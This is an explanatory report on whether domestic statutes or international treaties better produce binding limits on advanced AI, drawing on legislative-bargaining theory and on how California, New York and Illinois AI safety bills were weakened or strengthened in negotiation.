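# Domestic legislation versus international treaties as routes to binding limits on advanced AI

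## What counts as a binding limit on AI, and how do statutes and treaties create one?

Governments can restrict advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by statute or by treaty. A statute is a law that a legislature passes for its own territory. A treaty is an agreement between states, each of which must then make its own companies and agencies comply. Interest in legal limits grew quickly in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI argued for licensing the most powerful models, the European Union reworked its draft AI Act to cover them, and governments met in Britain for a summit on AI safety. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's study covering events to June 2026, reports that the US federal government then came to oppose state regulation of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), and that later summits focused more on investment and adoption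 than on safety. Several US states still passed laws, though these were milder than the boldest earlier bills.

Some people who wanted stronger rules now see a treaty, or an outright halt in development, as a way around legislatures. Others expect governments to make the same compromises in international talks. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a limit and whose consent each kind needs.

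### Limits, disclosure and promises

A binding limit here means a legal rule that forbids, caps or conditions the development or release of an AI system, with consequences for breach. On June 12, 2026, for example, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, two models from the AI company Anthropic. Breaches of US export controls carry civil and criminal penalties. The EU AI Act lets companies release their largest models if they evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Companies that breach these duties can be fined.

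A transparency duty is a legal requirement to publish or report something, and does not itself forbid any system. California's SB 53 mainly imposes this kind of duty, requiring the largest developers to publish the safety frameworks they follow. It has legal force, but a company can largely comply by publishing a lax framework and following it.

A voluntary commitment has no legal force. In September 2026, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls and outside audits. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that it created no new regulatory requirements.

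The same safety measure can take any of these forms. The signers of the Accord promised outside audits, California asks developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator, and Illinois has made outside evaluation compulsory. A limit in the strict sense would also stop the release of a model that failed its evaluation.

### How a bill becomes a US statute

Most of the companies with the strongest models are American, so the US Congress matters more to this question than any other legislature. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual path. A member introduces a bill, which goes to the committee responsible for its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can handle, and the chair decides which ones get attention, so a bill can fail because the chair never takes it up.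 If the chair takes up a bill, the committee may hold hearings and then a markup, a meeting at which members vote on amendments and can replace the entire text. The committee then sends the bill to the full chamber by majority vote.

In the House of Representatives, the majority party's leaders control what reaches the floor, and a simple majority can pass a contested bill fairly quickly. Passing one is harder in the Senate, which has no rule that lets a simple majority close debate on a bill and force a vote. Opponents can therefore filibuster, holding the bill up for as long as they like. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* describes cloture, the procedure for ending a filibuster. Sixteen senators file a motion to end debate, the Senate normally votes on it on the second day of session afterwards, and three-fifths of all senators, usually 60, must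 agree. Up to 30 more hours of consideration can follow. Opponents may be able to filibuster twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself.

In practice, 41 senators can block a bill that 59 support. They rarely need to make long speeches, because today a senator can simply object, as Mesa (2026) notes in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*. Sponsors also often accept changes they dislike to avoid a filibuster. Tax and spending measures can pass with 51 votes under a special budget procedure, but strict rules limit what they can contain, and a rule on which AI models a company may release would be unlikely to qualify.

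Both chambers must then agree to an identical text. They trade amendments or appoint a joint committee to write a compromise, which gives opponents another chance to remove provisions. The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Overrides are rare, so sponsors usually have to satisfy the President while writing the bill.

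The November 2026 elections show how far apart these thresholds are. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and, by NBC's estimate, 259 House seats. In *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, Stevenson (2026) calculated that a united party would still need four Republican senators for cloture, and 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. The political scientist Sarah Binder told Stevenson that a bill changed enough to win those four Republicans might attract a dozen or more, because few senators are near the ideological center. Winning the last few votes can therefore mean giving up much of a bill's original content. These calculations assume that each party votes as a bloc, but a vote on AI need not split along party lines.

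A Senate majority could weaken the filibuster by setting a new precedent with 51 votes. But according to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026), at least four members of the Democratic caucus have publicly opposed abolishing it, and the leadership can lose only five votes. Even if the filibuster were abolished, Trump could still veto bills until January 2029.

Congress can also delegate decisions to the executive branch. The June export directive needed no new vote because earlier statutes had already authorized the executive branch to control exports. A statute stays in force until Congress repeals it, and a repeal must go through the same legislative process as the original law.

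### How a treaty takes effect

US officials negotiate and sign treaties on the President's behalf, generally without consulting the Senate during the talks (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*). Signature alone does not bind the country to most modern treaties. The President sends the text to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee may propose amendments. Senators then vote on a resolution of ratification, which needs two-thirds of those present (Congressional Research Service, *Senate Consideration of Treaties*). If all 100 attend, it needs 67 votes, so 34 senators can defeat it. The House has no vote at this stage.

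The Senate can attach conditions when it approves a treaty. A reservation changes what the United States owes under the treaty and requires the other party's acceptance. An understanding records how the Senate reads a provision, and a declaration states its opinion on a related matter. Senators can also amend the treaty's text, but that reopens negotiations, because the other governments must agree to the change. The Senate rule on treaties, as published by the government's printing office, requires two-thirds for final approval but only a majority for almost every other question. A simple majority can therefore attach a reservation that weakens the treaty, and the treaty's supporters must then accept it or lose the treaty.

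The President, not the Senate, ratifies treaties. Arthur Rynearson, who drafted legislation for the Senate, explained in an interview with the U.S. Senate that the President needs its consent to ratify a treaty but may still decline to do so after receiving it. A President who does ratify must accept the Senate's conditions. The government then exchanges formal documents with the other party or, for a treaty among many states, deposits them with an agreed keeper. The treaty sets when it enters into force. It often requires a minimum number of ratifications, so the date also depends on other countries' procedures.

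Many treaties have no effect in American courts even after ratification. Lawyers call their provisions non-self-executing, which means that they bind the United States toward other states but nobody can enforce them at home until Congress passes implementing legislation. An AI treaty would almost certainly need such legislation because it would have to regulate private companies, probably with criminal penalties and publicly funded inspectors, and US lawyers generally hold that a treaty cannot by itself create a crime or spend public money. Its supporters would need 67 senators for the treaty, and a majority of the House, 60 senators and a presidential signature for the implementing bill. They could seek both approvals at once.

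Leaving a treaty is easier than joining one. Modern treaties commonly let a party withdraw after a notice period, and US presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a vote in Congress. A president cannot repeal a statute alone, although weak enforcement can have nearly the same effect.

### Executive agreements

Presidents can avoid the two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement, which still binds the country under international law. Mulligan cites estimates that more than 90 percent of US international agreements take this form. Some carry out a treaty that the Senate has already approved. Others, such as the North American Free Trade Agreement, are congressional-executive agreements, which both chambers authorize through ordinary legislation. An AI agreement in that form would need 60 votes in the Senate instead of 67, but it would also have to pass the House.

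A sole executive agreement rests on the President's own constitutional powers and needs no vote. It is quick, but it gives a weak basis for ordering private companies to stop an activity, and it is unclear whether courts would give it effect if Congress objects. It is also easy to leave. Barack Obama brought the United States into the Paris Agreement on climate change through an executive agreement, and Donald Trump later withdrew.

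The courts have never settled which subjects require a treaty. Among the scholars Mulligan cites, John Yoo argued that arms control requires one but international commerce does not, while others regard the congressional-executive agreement as a complete substitute for a treaty. A pact on advanced AI could plausibly count as either arms control or commerce, so its opponents could argue that the President had chosen the wrong procedure.

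### Where a moratorium fits

A moratorium halts an activity for a set time or until a condition is met. The word describes what a rule requires, not how it is adopted, so a moratorium is not a third route beside statutes and treaties, though people often list it as one. If companies agree among themselves to pause, the moratorium is voluntary and any of them can resume. If Congress orders the pause, the bill needs 60 senators like any other. If governments agree on a moratorium, they need a treaty or an executive agreement, with the approvals already described. Some campaigners want no superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. This would be a conditional moratorium, and it too would need a statute, a treaty or an executive agreement to be binding.

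"Moratorium" can also refer to a pause on regulating AI rather than developing it, which causes some confusion. In 2025, Congress debated and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation.

### Measuring dilution

Dilution is the loss of strength between a rule's first published text and the text that takes effect. A rule can lose strength in several places while keeping its title and most of its wording, so comparing the two texts requires checking six things.

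- Whom does it cover? The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. California's threshold is ten times higher. In May 2026, CSIS reports, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above the higher line and about fifteen between the two.
- What does it require? The answer may be a ban, a cap, a condition or only a report. A duty to be able to shut a model down appeared in a California bill of 2024 and in none of the newer bills that CSIS examined there and in Illinois, Michigan and New York.
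- Who checks? The EU's code of practice for large models calls for outside evaluators, but a company can do without them if its model resembles one already considered safe, or if it cannot find a suitable expert.
- What is the penalty? A fine that would ruin a small firm may mean little to one with billions in revenue, and a treaty may provide no penalty beyond the displeasure of the other parties.
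- When does it start? A statute can set a late date, and a treaty that waits for a certain number of ratifications may never start.
- How does it end? It may expire on a fixed date, or a party may be free to leave on short notice.

A text can become weaker on one of these points and stronger on another, so no single score captures the change. The result also depends on the starting point, because counting from the first published text leaves out whatever the drafters gave up in private. After Anthropic limited the release of Mythos in April 2026 because of its ability to find software flaws, the White House adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was studying an order that would require such models to be shown safe before release. The order issued in June only invited companies to give the government early access. A comparison starting from the published order would show no weakening.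 Counting from the first published text can also overstate the loss, if a sponsor included demands only to trade them away.

Three claims about the choice between legislation and treaties need testing against this record. The first is that bargaining weakens AI laws. CSIS's comparison of nine frameworks partly supports this, because the strictest state proposals failed while those close to existing industry practice passed. But a bill that fails has not been diluted in the sense used here. Measuring how much bargaining weakened a bill requires comparing its successive versions.

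Another claim is that treaties and moratoriums avoid this weakening. Evidence for that claim would be cases in which states agreed on a strict text and kept it strict through ratification and enforcement. The rival claim is that these routes only move the bargaining, first to talks between governments and then back to national legislatures. This is partly true in the United States, where a treaty still has to pass the Senate and will usually need a statute as well. But these steps don't necessarily weaken the treaty. Senators may receive a finished text from many governments that nobody is willing to reopen, and then they can only approve or reject it.

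## Why does legislative bargaining weaken some bills and strengthen others?

When legislators can only approve or reject a text, whoever wrote it has a lot of power over the result. How much power depends mainly on what happens if the vote fails. Political scientists have studied this with models that reduce a legislature to a few actors with known preferences. The models leave out much of real politics, but they help explain why one bill loses much of its strength while another passes almost intact.

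### Take-it-or-leave-it offers

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied local votes on public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget and residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, spending falls back to a level that the law sets in advance, such as last year's budget or zero. Earlier theory held that majority voting yields the budget preferred by the median voter, the voter whose preferred budget is in the middle. Romer and Rosenthal showed that an official who controls what goes on the ballot can propose more than the median voter wants and still win, as long as a majority prefers the proposal to the fallback.

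The worse the fallback, the more the official can ask for. If a no vote would close the schools, most residents will accept an inflated budget. Oregon let each school district spend a certain amount without a vote, based on its spending in 1916. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that, other things equal, districts with a low 1916 base would spend more, because their voters faced a worse alternative. If the fallback already provides as much spending as the median voter wants, no larger budget can pass.

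The model assumes a single vote on a single issue, and a proposer who knows what every voter wants. Rosenthal himself acknowledged in *The Setter Model* (2012) that these restrictions are severe. But legislators, like voters, compare an offer with what they will get if they refuse it, so the reasoning also applies to bills.

### A worked example

Suppose a state is considering a law on advanced AI. Its strictness can range from 0, no rule, to 10, a complete ban on developing the most capable systems. Each actor prefers the outcome nearest its ideal and accepts any offer at least as close to that ideal as the status quo. The status quo is 0, the legislature's pivotal voter wants 6, and the governor wants 2. The legislature doesn't have the votes to override a veto.

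If the legislature makes the final offer, the governor has to choose between its bill and no law. The governor's ideal is 2, so a law at 4 is as far from it as no law, which is at 0. The governor will therefore sign anything up to 4, and the legislature passes a bill at 4. If the governor makes the final offer, the law ends up at 2, because the legislature's pivotal voter still prefers that to no law. A governor can come close to making the final offer by demanding changes to a bill that has already passed, as New York's governor did with the state's AI safety law.

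Neither result depends on the first draft. A sponsor who starts at 6 and one who starts at 9 both end up with 4, although the second bill appears to have been weakened much more.

The strictest law the governor will sign is twice the governor's ideal minus the status quo. With an ideal of 2 and no existing law (0), that limit is 4. If a law at 1 is already in force, the limit falls to 3. If a law at 2 is in force, the governor already has the ideal outcome and blocks any change.

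An accident or an election can make the law stricter by moving someone's ideal point. Suppose an AI system causes serious harm and the governor now wants 3 instead of 2. The strictest law the governor will sign rises from 4 to 6, which is the legislature's ideal point, so a one-point shift makes the law two points stricter. If the accident moves only the legislature, from 6 to 8, the law stays at 4 because the governor will still sign nothing stricter. Electing a governor who wants 5 also produces a law at 6, while electing one who wants 1 lowers it to 2.

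| Situation | Result if the legislature makes the final offer | Result if the governor makes the final offer |
|---|---|---|
| No law; legislature wants 6, governor 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Law at 1 already in force | 3 | 2 |
| Law at 2 already in force | 2 (no change) | 2 (no change) |
| No law; accident moves governor to 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Law at 2 in force; accident moves governor to 3 | 4 | 3 |
| No law; accident moves only the legislature, to 8 | 4 | 2 |
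| No law; new governor wants 5 | 6 | 5 |
| No law; new governor wants 1 | 2 | 1 |

Real legislators don't know a governor's limit exactly, and this uncertainty can weaken a bill further. Suppose they think the limit is equally likely to be 3 or 4. A bill at 3 is sure to pass, but a bill at 4 risks a veto, which would leave no law. On average, the bill at 4 leaves the legislature four points from its ideal of 6, while the bill at 3 leaves it three points away. The legislature will choose the bill at 3, even if the governor would have signed the stricter one.

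### Pivotal voters in Congress

Krehbiel argued in *Pivotal Politics* that a bill's fate in the US Congress often depends on the legislator whose vote would end a filibuster or override a veto, rather than the one who completes a simple majority. If all 100 senators were ranked from the one who wants the strictest AI rules to the one who wants the weakest, the 60th would cast the deciding vote to end a filibuster and the 67th to override a veto.

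Magazinnik's Massachusetts Institute of Technology lecture slides, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, describe Krehbiel's order of moves. The median legislator first proposes a bill or keeps the status quo. A proposed bill must then survive any filibuster or veto.

Suppose that bills are scored by strictness, with no law at 0. The median senator wants a 6, the 60th senator wants a 3, and the President would sign whatever passes. If no law is in force, the 60th senator will accept anything up to 6, because 6 is no further from 3 than 0 is, so the median senator gets the bill they want. If the current law is a 2, the 60th senator will accept at most a 4. If it is a 3, the 60th senator will block any increase, even though a majority wants one. Magazinnik points out that a more extreme status quo allows a bigger change, while a moderate one is hard to move. Krehbiel (1996), in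 *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock*, concluded that supermajority rules can produce this deadlock even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency.

*Revolving Gridlock*, a book on US policy from Carter to Clinton, applies this theory to the minimum wage, which was $3.35 an hour when George H. W. Bush became President in 1989. In the book's account, the legislator whose vote would decide a veto override preferred $4.00 and would accept up to $4.65, which is as far above $4.00 as $3.35 is below it. Democrats first proposed $4.65, Bush supported $4.25, and the Senate voted for $4.55.

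By this calculation, $4.55 should have survived a veto. But when Bush vetoed the bill, the House failed to override him, and Congress then settled for $4.25. The estimate of the pivotal legislator's position may have been wrong. Bush's counteroffer had also improved the fallback, because a legislator who wanted $4.00 and expected $4.25 after a successful veto had no reason to support $4.55.

The case also shows that the status quo can shift without any change to the law's text. Inflation had eroded the value of the $3.35 minimum wage until even fairly conservative legislators wanted an increase. An AI law can similarly become outdated if new systems create dangers it doesn't cover, and more legislators may then want a stronger rule.

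The evidence for the pivotal-voter theory is mixed. The filibuster explains little about US lawmaking before the 1970s, when senators used it less freely. The theory's predictions also depend on placing legislators along a single line, and researchers usually infer those positions from votes that the bargaining has already influenced.

### Adding more veto players

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, extended this analysis to all types of government and later developed it at length in *Veto Players* (2002). Constitutions create some veto players, such as the US President, House and Senate. Coalition politics creates others, because a party in a governing coalition can often block its partners. In the European Union, the Council of Ministers and Parliament must agree on laws, and usually the European Commission must as well.

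Tsebelis argued that policy is harder to change when there are more veto players, their preferences are further apart, and each is more united internally. If few alternatives are acceptable to all of them, any change will be small. The right to propose then gives the proposer less influence, because there are few options to choose from.

Counting veto players can mislead if their positions are ignored. In the worked example, adding a second chamber that wants 4 changes nothing, because it would accept anything up to 8 and the governor's limit of 4 still binds. A second chamber that wants 1 would reduce the limit to 2. The veto player whose ideal is closest to the status quo sets the limit on change, so one reluctant veto player can matter more than several moderate ones.

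Trading across issues can loosen that limit. A law at 5 is one point worse for the governor than no law, but the governor will sign it if the legislature also funds a project that the governor values at more than one point. An unrelated provision can therefore make an AI law stronger, although it may lose votes from members who oppose the spending.

### Who may propose and who may amend

In many legislatures, several members compete to make proposals. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) models this competition and finds that the outcome depends on the rules for proposing and voting. In the simplest version, members divide a fixed sum of money by majority vote. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, and if it fails, the random choice is repeated. Under a closed rule, members vote on each proposal without amending it.

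The proposer needs only a bare majority, and can win each partner by offering what that partner would expect from another round. Suppose five members are dividing a sum of money and lose nothing by waiting. Each can expect a fifth of the money on average if bargaining starts again, so the proposer gives two partners a fifth each, keeps three-fifths, and leaves the other two members with nothing. The proposer keeps even more when members are impatient. If the money loses 10 percent of its value with every round of delay, partners accept 18 percent each and the proposer keeps 64 percent. In general, the proposer keeps a share of 1 − *δ*(*n* − 1)/(2*n*), where *n* is the number of members and *δ*, the discount factor, is the present value of one dollar received a round later.

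Amendments weaken the proposer, but they also take time. Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, analyzed bargaining in which another member, chosen at random, can either endorse a proposal or amend it. The proposer wants to offer enough to prevent an amendment but doesn't know who will get the chance to make one. Satisfying everyone would require conceding too much, so the best proposal usually satisfies only some members, and the rest amend it if they can. The resulting delays can be so harmful that every member would have been better off, on average, under a closed rule, which bars amendments. Britz and Gersbach suggest letting a small representative committee amend freely and then giving the full legislature a single yes-or-no vote.

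Sponsors of an AI bill can offer concessions in exchange for votes, such as exemptions, later starting dates and research money. A sponsor who is two votes short has reason to look for the two members who ask for the least. Those members may not have the best objections to the bill, so the concessions may do little to improve it.

Amendments can also make a bill stricter. Suppose we rate laws by strictness, with 0 meaning no law. There is currently no law, a committee chair wants a 3, the full chamber's pivotal voter wants a 6, and the governor would sign either. Under a closed rule, which bars amendments, the chair offers 3 and the chamber accepts it. If members can amend the bill, they raise it to 6. But a chair who wanted a 2 would expect this and keep the bill in committee, because 6 is further from 2 than 0 is. Allowing amendments can therefore strengthen the bills that reach a vote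 while reducing how many do.

### How lobbying changes the result

Magazinnik notes that Krehbiel's model has no interest groups. The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why some groups organize more easily than others. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $100 million each and benefit 100 million people by $10 each. Its total benefit is twice its cost, but each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, while few people will spend much time defending $10. People can also enjoy the benefit without helping to pay for a campaign, so many will leave the work to others.

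Rules on advanced AI fit this description fairly well. A few developers would bear most of the direct costs, while the benefit of preventing an accident would be spread across the public. But not all concentrated interests oppose regulation. A large developer may support a rule that it already follows and its rivals don't, and wealthy donors can fund groups that campaign for stricter laws.

Lobbying can affect a bill without changing anyone's mind. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) models it as help for legislators who already share the lobbyist's aims. Lobbyists give these allies policy information, political intelligence and labor, which lets them do more on an issue than their own staff could manage. This would explain why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them, which would make little sense if they were trying to buy or change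 votes.

In the worked example, this kind of help doesn't change any ideal point, but it can still influence which outcome between 2 and 4 becomes law, for example by giving one side ready-made amendments and a better idea of what the governor will sign. Ellis and Groll add in *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* that policymakers short of resources can deliberately encourage lobbyists to provide some of this help. A legislature with few technical staff may therefore depend on advice about what is feasible from the companies it wants to regulate.

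The effect of lobbying on laws is hard to measure, partly because interest groups lobby most when they already expect a close contest. In *Protection for Free?* (2013), Ludema, Mayda and Mishra examined US bills from 1999 to 2006 that would suspend tariffs on particular imported goods. A suspension was less likely when competing American firms voiced opposition, even if they spent nothing on lobbying. Lobbying spending also mattered, making a suspension more likely when it came from supporters and less likely when it came from opponents. Few voters noticed these narrow bills, so a handful of firms could supply much of the information that Congress had.

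Broader research has found a weaker link between money and results. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 US policy issues for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). Policy on most of them didn't change over about four years, and the better-funded side won only slightly more often than chance. Neither study covers AI, but together they suggest that lobbying influences obscure details more than prominent decisions, and that defending the status quo is easier than changing it. A well-known AI bill could still pass with definitions and exemptions that weaken it considerably.

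### When a weaker text is the better one

The strictest version of a bill does not always work best, because drafters make mistakes and legislators often can't predict what a policy will do or how voters will react. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, to cover catastrophic illness. It repealed most of the expansion the next year, after many beneficiaries objected to paying for it. *Revolving Gridlock* treats this as a policy that went too far to keep enough support. An amendment that narrows an AI bill may similarly remove a duty that companies cannot carry out, or one that would provoke repeal.

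Making it easier to pass laws also has drawbacks. LegBranch's *How filibustering and strategic parties contribute to gridlock* describes how the Senate considered health care and tax bills under the special budget procedure in 2017. Republican senators had to vote for bills they had publicly criticized or against bills they had promised to support. Without the filibuster, party pressure could push through bills that some of their own supporters considered flawed.

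Other concessions may fix no flaw in the bill but win votes it needs. In the worked example, a legislature that insists on 6 gets a veto and stays at 0. If it accepts 4, it gets a weaker law than it wanted but a stronger one than it had. The concession is a loss only if the sponsors could have passed something stronger, which is often hard to know even afterwards.

A compromise may also last longer. Once a law at 4 is in force, the legislature and the governor who wants 2 must both agree to weaken or strengthen it. An expiry date removes this protection, because the fallback returns to 0 when the law expires, and a governor who makes the final offer can then renew it at 2.

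That durability makes the law harder to update. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* summarizes the usual view that countries with many veto players keep their policy commitments better but adapt more slowly. Tsebelis declined to say which is preferable, because that depends on whether the existing policy is good. For AI, it depends on whether the first law gives regulators enough power to deal with systems that don't exist yet. If it does, they can respond without another vote. Otherwise, the veto players who kept the law weak can also stop the legislature from correcting it.

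## What did bargaining do to the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois?

The US states of California and New York passed laws on catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models in 2025, and Illinois passed one in 2026. None of the three laws directly bans companies from releasing a dangerous model. The California and New York legislatures each approved a bill with such a ban, but California's governor vetoed that state's bill, and New York's governor signed the other only after legislators agreed to remove the ban. Illinois made its law stricter in a smaller way, by adding a requirement that companies hire outside auditors, which the other two laws lack.

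### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied only to "covered models", and the definition of that term changed first. The version that passed the Senate covered any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much computation in 2024. Developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of performance, so the second test would have caught more and more models below the threshold.

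In June 2024 Wiener narrowed the definition to models that both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The blogger thezvi objected in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the law would now weaken over time, because $100 million buys more computing every year. The post cites an estimate that 10^26 operations already cost about $70 million. At that price, a model would have needed about 1.4 times the compute threshold before the law applied, and about 2.9 times if prices halved.

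The same amendments also fixed a flaw in the earlier text, which might have made a company that published a model responsible for whatever others later built from it. They shifted that responsibility to anyone who retrained the model with more than a quarter of its original computation. Thezvi welcomed this change and expected the $100 million cost test to matter little, since the largest models would soon cost far more.

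The next round made the bill stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on June 18, proposed outside audits from 2028 and removed an exemption for models that developers judged to lack hazardous capabilities. It also let a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, revise the compute threshold from 2027. The bill already required developers to be able to shut a model down before they began training it, and to write a safety protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that it would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from weapons and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Fines could reach 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, and 30 percent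 for later violations.

In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators dropped the Division and put limits on enforcement before harm had occurred. Wiener accepted much of this. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes, which abolished the Division and moved its main duties to an existing agency. Companies would still have had to state that they were complying, but no longer under penalty of perjury. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary negligence standard, which asks whether a developer took the precautions a reasonable person would have taken.

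The change to enforcement probably weakened the bill most. It would have let the state seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so a company that skipped its tests could have escaped a fine if neither resulted. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, presents this as a clarification. Some of the August amendments did strengthen the bill. Companies would have had to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions, and auditors who knowingly misreported their findings could have faced penalties.

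The concessions won over Anthropic but not OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21 that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic was not certain. OpenAI wrote the same day to oppose the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate these risks. Opposition in the Senate grew even as the bill became weaker, from one vote against the original in May to nine against the final version. Published counts of the Assembly vote differ, but all show fewer than the 54 votes (two-thirds of its 80 members) needed to override a veto.

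Newsom vetoed the bill in September. In his veto message, quoted by CSIS, he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. Wiener had added the $100 million test to reassure smaller developers, and that concession made the bill more open to this objection. The objection may not have been decisive, though, since a year later Newsom signed a law that placed most of its duties on an even narrower group of large companies.

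### What returned in SB 53

Newsom also commissioned an expert report, which appeared in June 2025 and recommended transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener had by then introduced SB 53, which began as a bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. In July, he added duties to publish a safety framework and hire an outside evaluator. The final text dropped the duty to hire an evaluator and required large developers only to disclose how far they used outside evaluators.

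Legislators made two other changes, according to CSIS. They dropped a procedure that would have let the state's attorney general propose rules for smaller developers that turned out to pose catastrophic risks. They also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50, which made the law slightly broader.

Whether bargaining weakened SB 53 depends on what the law is compared with. It is much stronger than the bill's first text, weaker than the July version, and weaker still than SB 1047. Like SB 1047, it protects whistleblowers and requires written safety plans and incident reports, but it leaves out SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases, shutdown capability requirement and checks on customers of large computing centers. SB 1047 would have given companies 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 usually gives them 15 days. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per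 violation, while a first fine under SB 1047 could have reached $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to develop.

Most of that difference never appears as an amendment, because Wiener left out of the new bill what Newsom had rejected in the old one. The bargaining models would predict this of a sponsor who has learned roughly what the governor will accept. Comparing SB 53's successive texts therefore misses the largest concession.

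Industry pressure continued while the legislature worked on SB 53. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a letter urging Newsom to align California's rules with national and international standards. The company warned that a patchwork of state laws could slow innovation without making AI safer. Newsom signed the bill in September, and it took effect in January 2026.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill, which prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It covered developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on training computation, whatever their revenue. The maximum fines were $10 million for a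 first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts SB 1047 would have allowed for a model that cost $100 million to train.

An early version had gone further, with whistleblower protection and independent audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the audits were dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

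In New York, the governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators pass "chapter amendments" to it the following year. In December, with days left to sign or veto the RAISE Act, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its entire text with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53. Lapowsky reported this in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, citing two anonymous people who had read the proposal.

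The substitution would have weakened the bill in several places at once:

- The ban on dangerous releases would go. A company would have to publish its test results but could release a model that had failed.
- Companies would report an incident only after it had caused harm, not once they had evidence of an increased risk.
- The main duties would fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up could spend heavily on a powerful model and stay exempt until it had customers.
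- Fines would stop at $1 million.
- The bill would no longer mention distillation, the use of a large model's outputs to train a smaller one. The sponsors had included it so that the law would reach companies such as China's DeepSeek.

Lapowsky's sources also said that Hochul had gone further than the local industry wanted. They said the lobbying group Tech:NYC had preferred some of RAISE's wording to California's in talks with lawmakers, and that the proposal did not reflect those preferences. The claim needs some caution because the sources clearly disliked the proposal and Tech:NYC declined to comment. If it is true, pressure from Tech:NYC cannot explain the whole rewrite. A wish to match California would explain it better, and some people were already suggesting SB 53 as the basis for a national standard.

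Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes what legislators recovered by negotiating changes to the proposal. Companies must report a serious incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and the duty to report applies as soon as they reasonably believe that one has occurred. Their safety plans must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, while California requires only a description of their approach. A new office in the state's financial regulator oversees the law. The sponsors did not recover the release ban or the original test of which companies the law covers.

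Hochul signed the bill in December, and the agreed amendments followed in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the amendments cut both maximum fines by 90 percent, leaving a company to risk $1 million the first time it breaks the law and $3 million after that. They also delayed enforcement until January 2027. For a company with revenue just above $500 million, the smallest subject to the main duties, a first fine could be at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

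The amended law does grant powers that California's does not. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement of its ownership and contacts and paying a share of the new office's costs. This is formally a condition on development, but it concerns paperwork, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid share. The office's power to make rules may matter more, because it lets the office impose further reporting and publication duties without a new vote in the legislature.

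Gounardes called New York's final law the strongest in the country, and Bores said it proved that states could go further than California's SB 53. One of Lapowsky's sources had said of the first proposal that signing it would be little different from vetoing it, because companies already had to meet the same duties in California. That criticism applies less to the final law, mainly because it requires faster reporting and creates a new office.

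### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois legislators often file bills with almost no content and fill them in later. SB 315 began this way in January 2025, so comparing its first text with the final law would be meaningless. Related bills make a better baseline. Representative Daniel Didech's *HB3506* (2025) proposed annual outside audits and a public risk report every 90 days. A year later, state senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced two bills on the same day. *SB3312* (2026) resembled California's law, and its official summary mentions no audits. *SB3261* (2026) included audits, along with child safety rules for chatbots.

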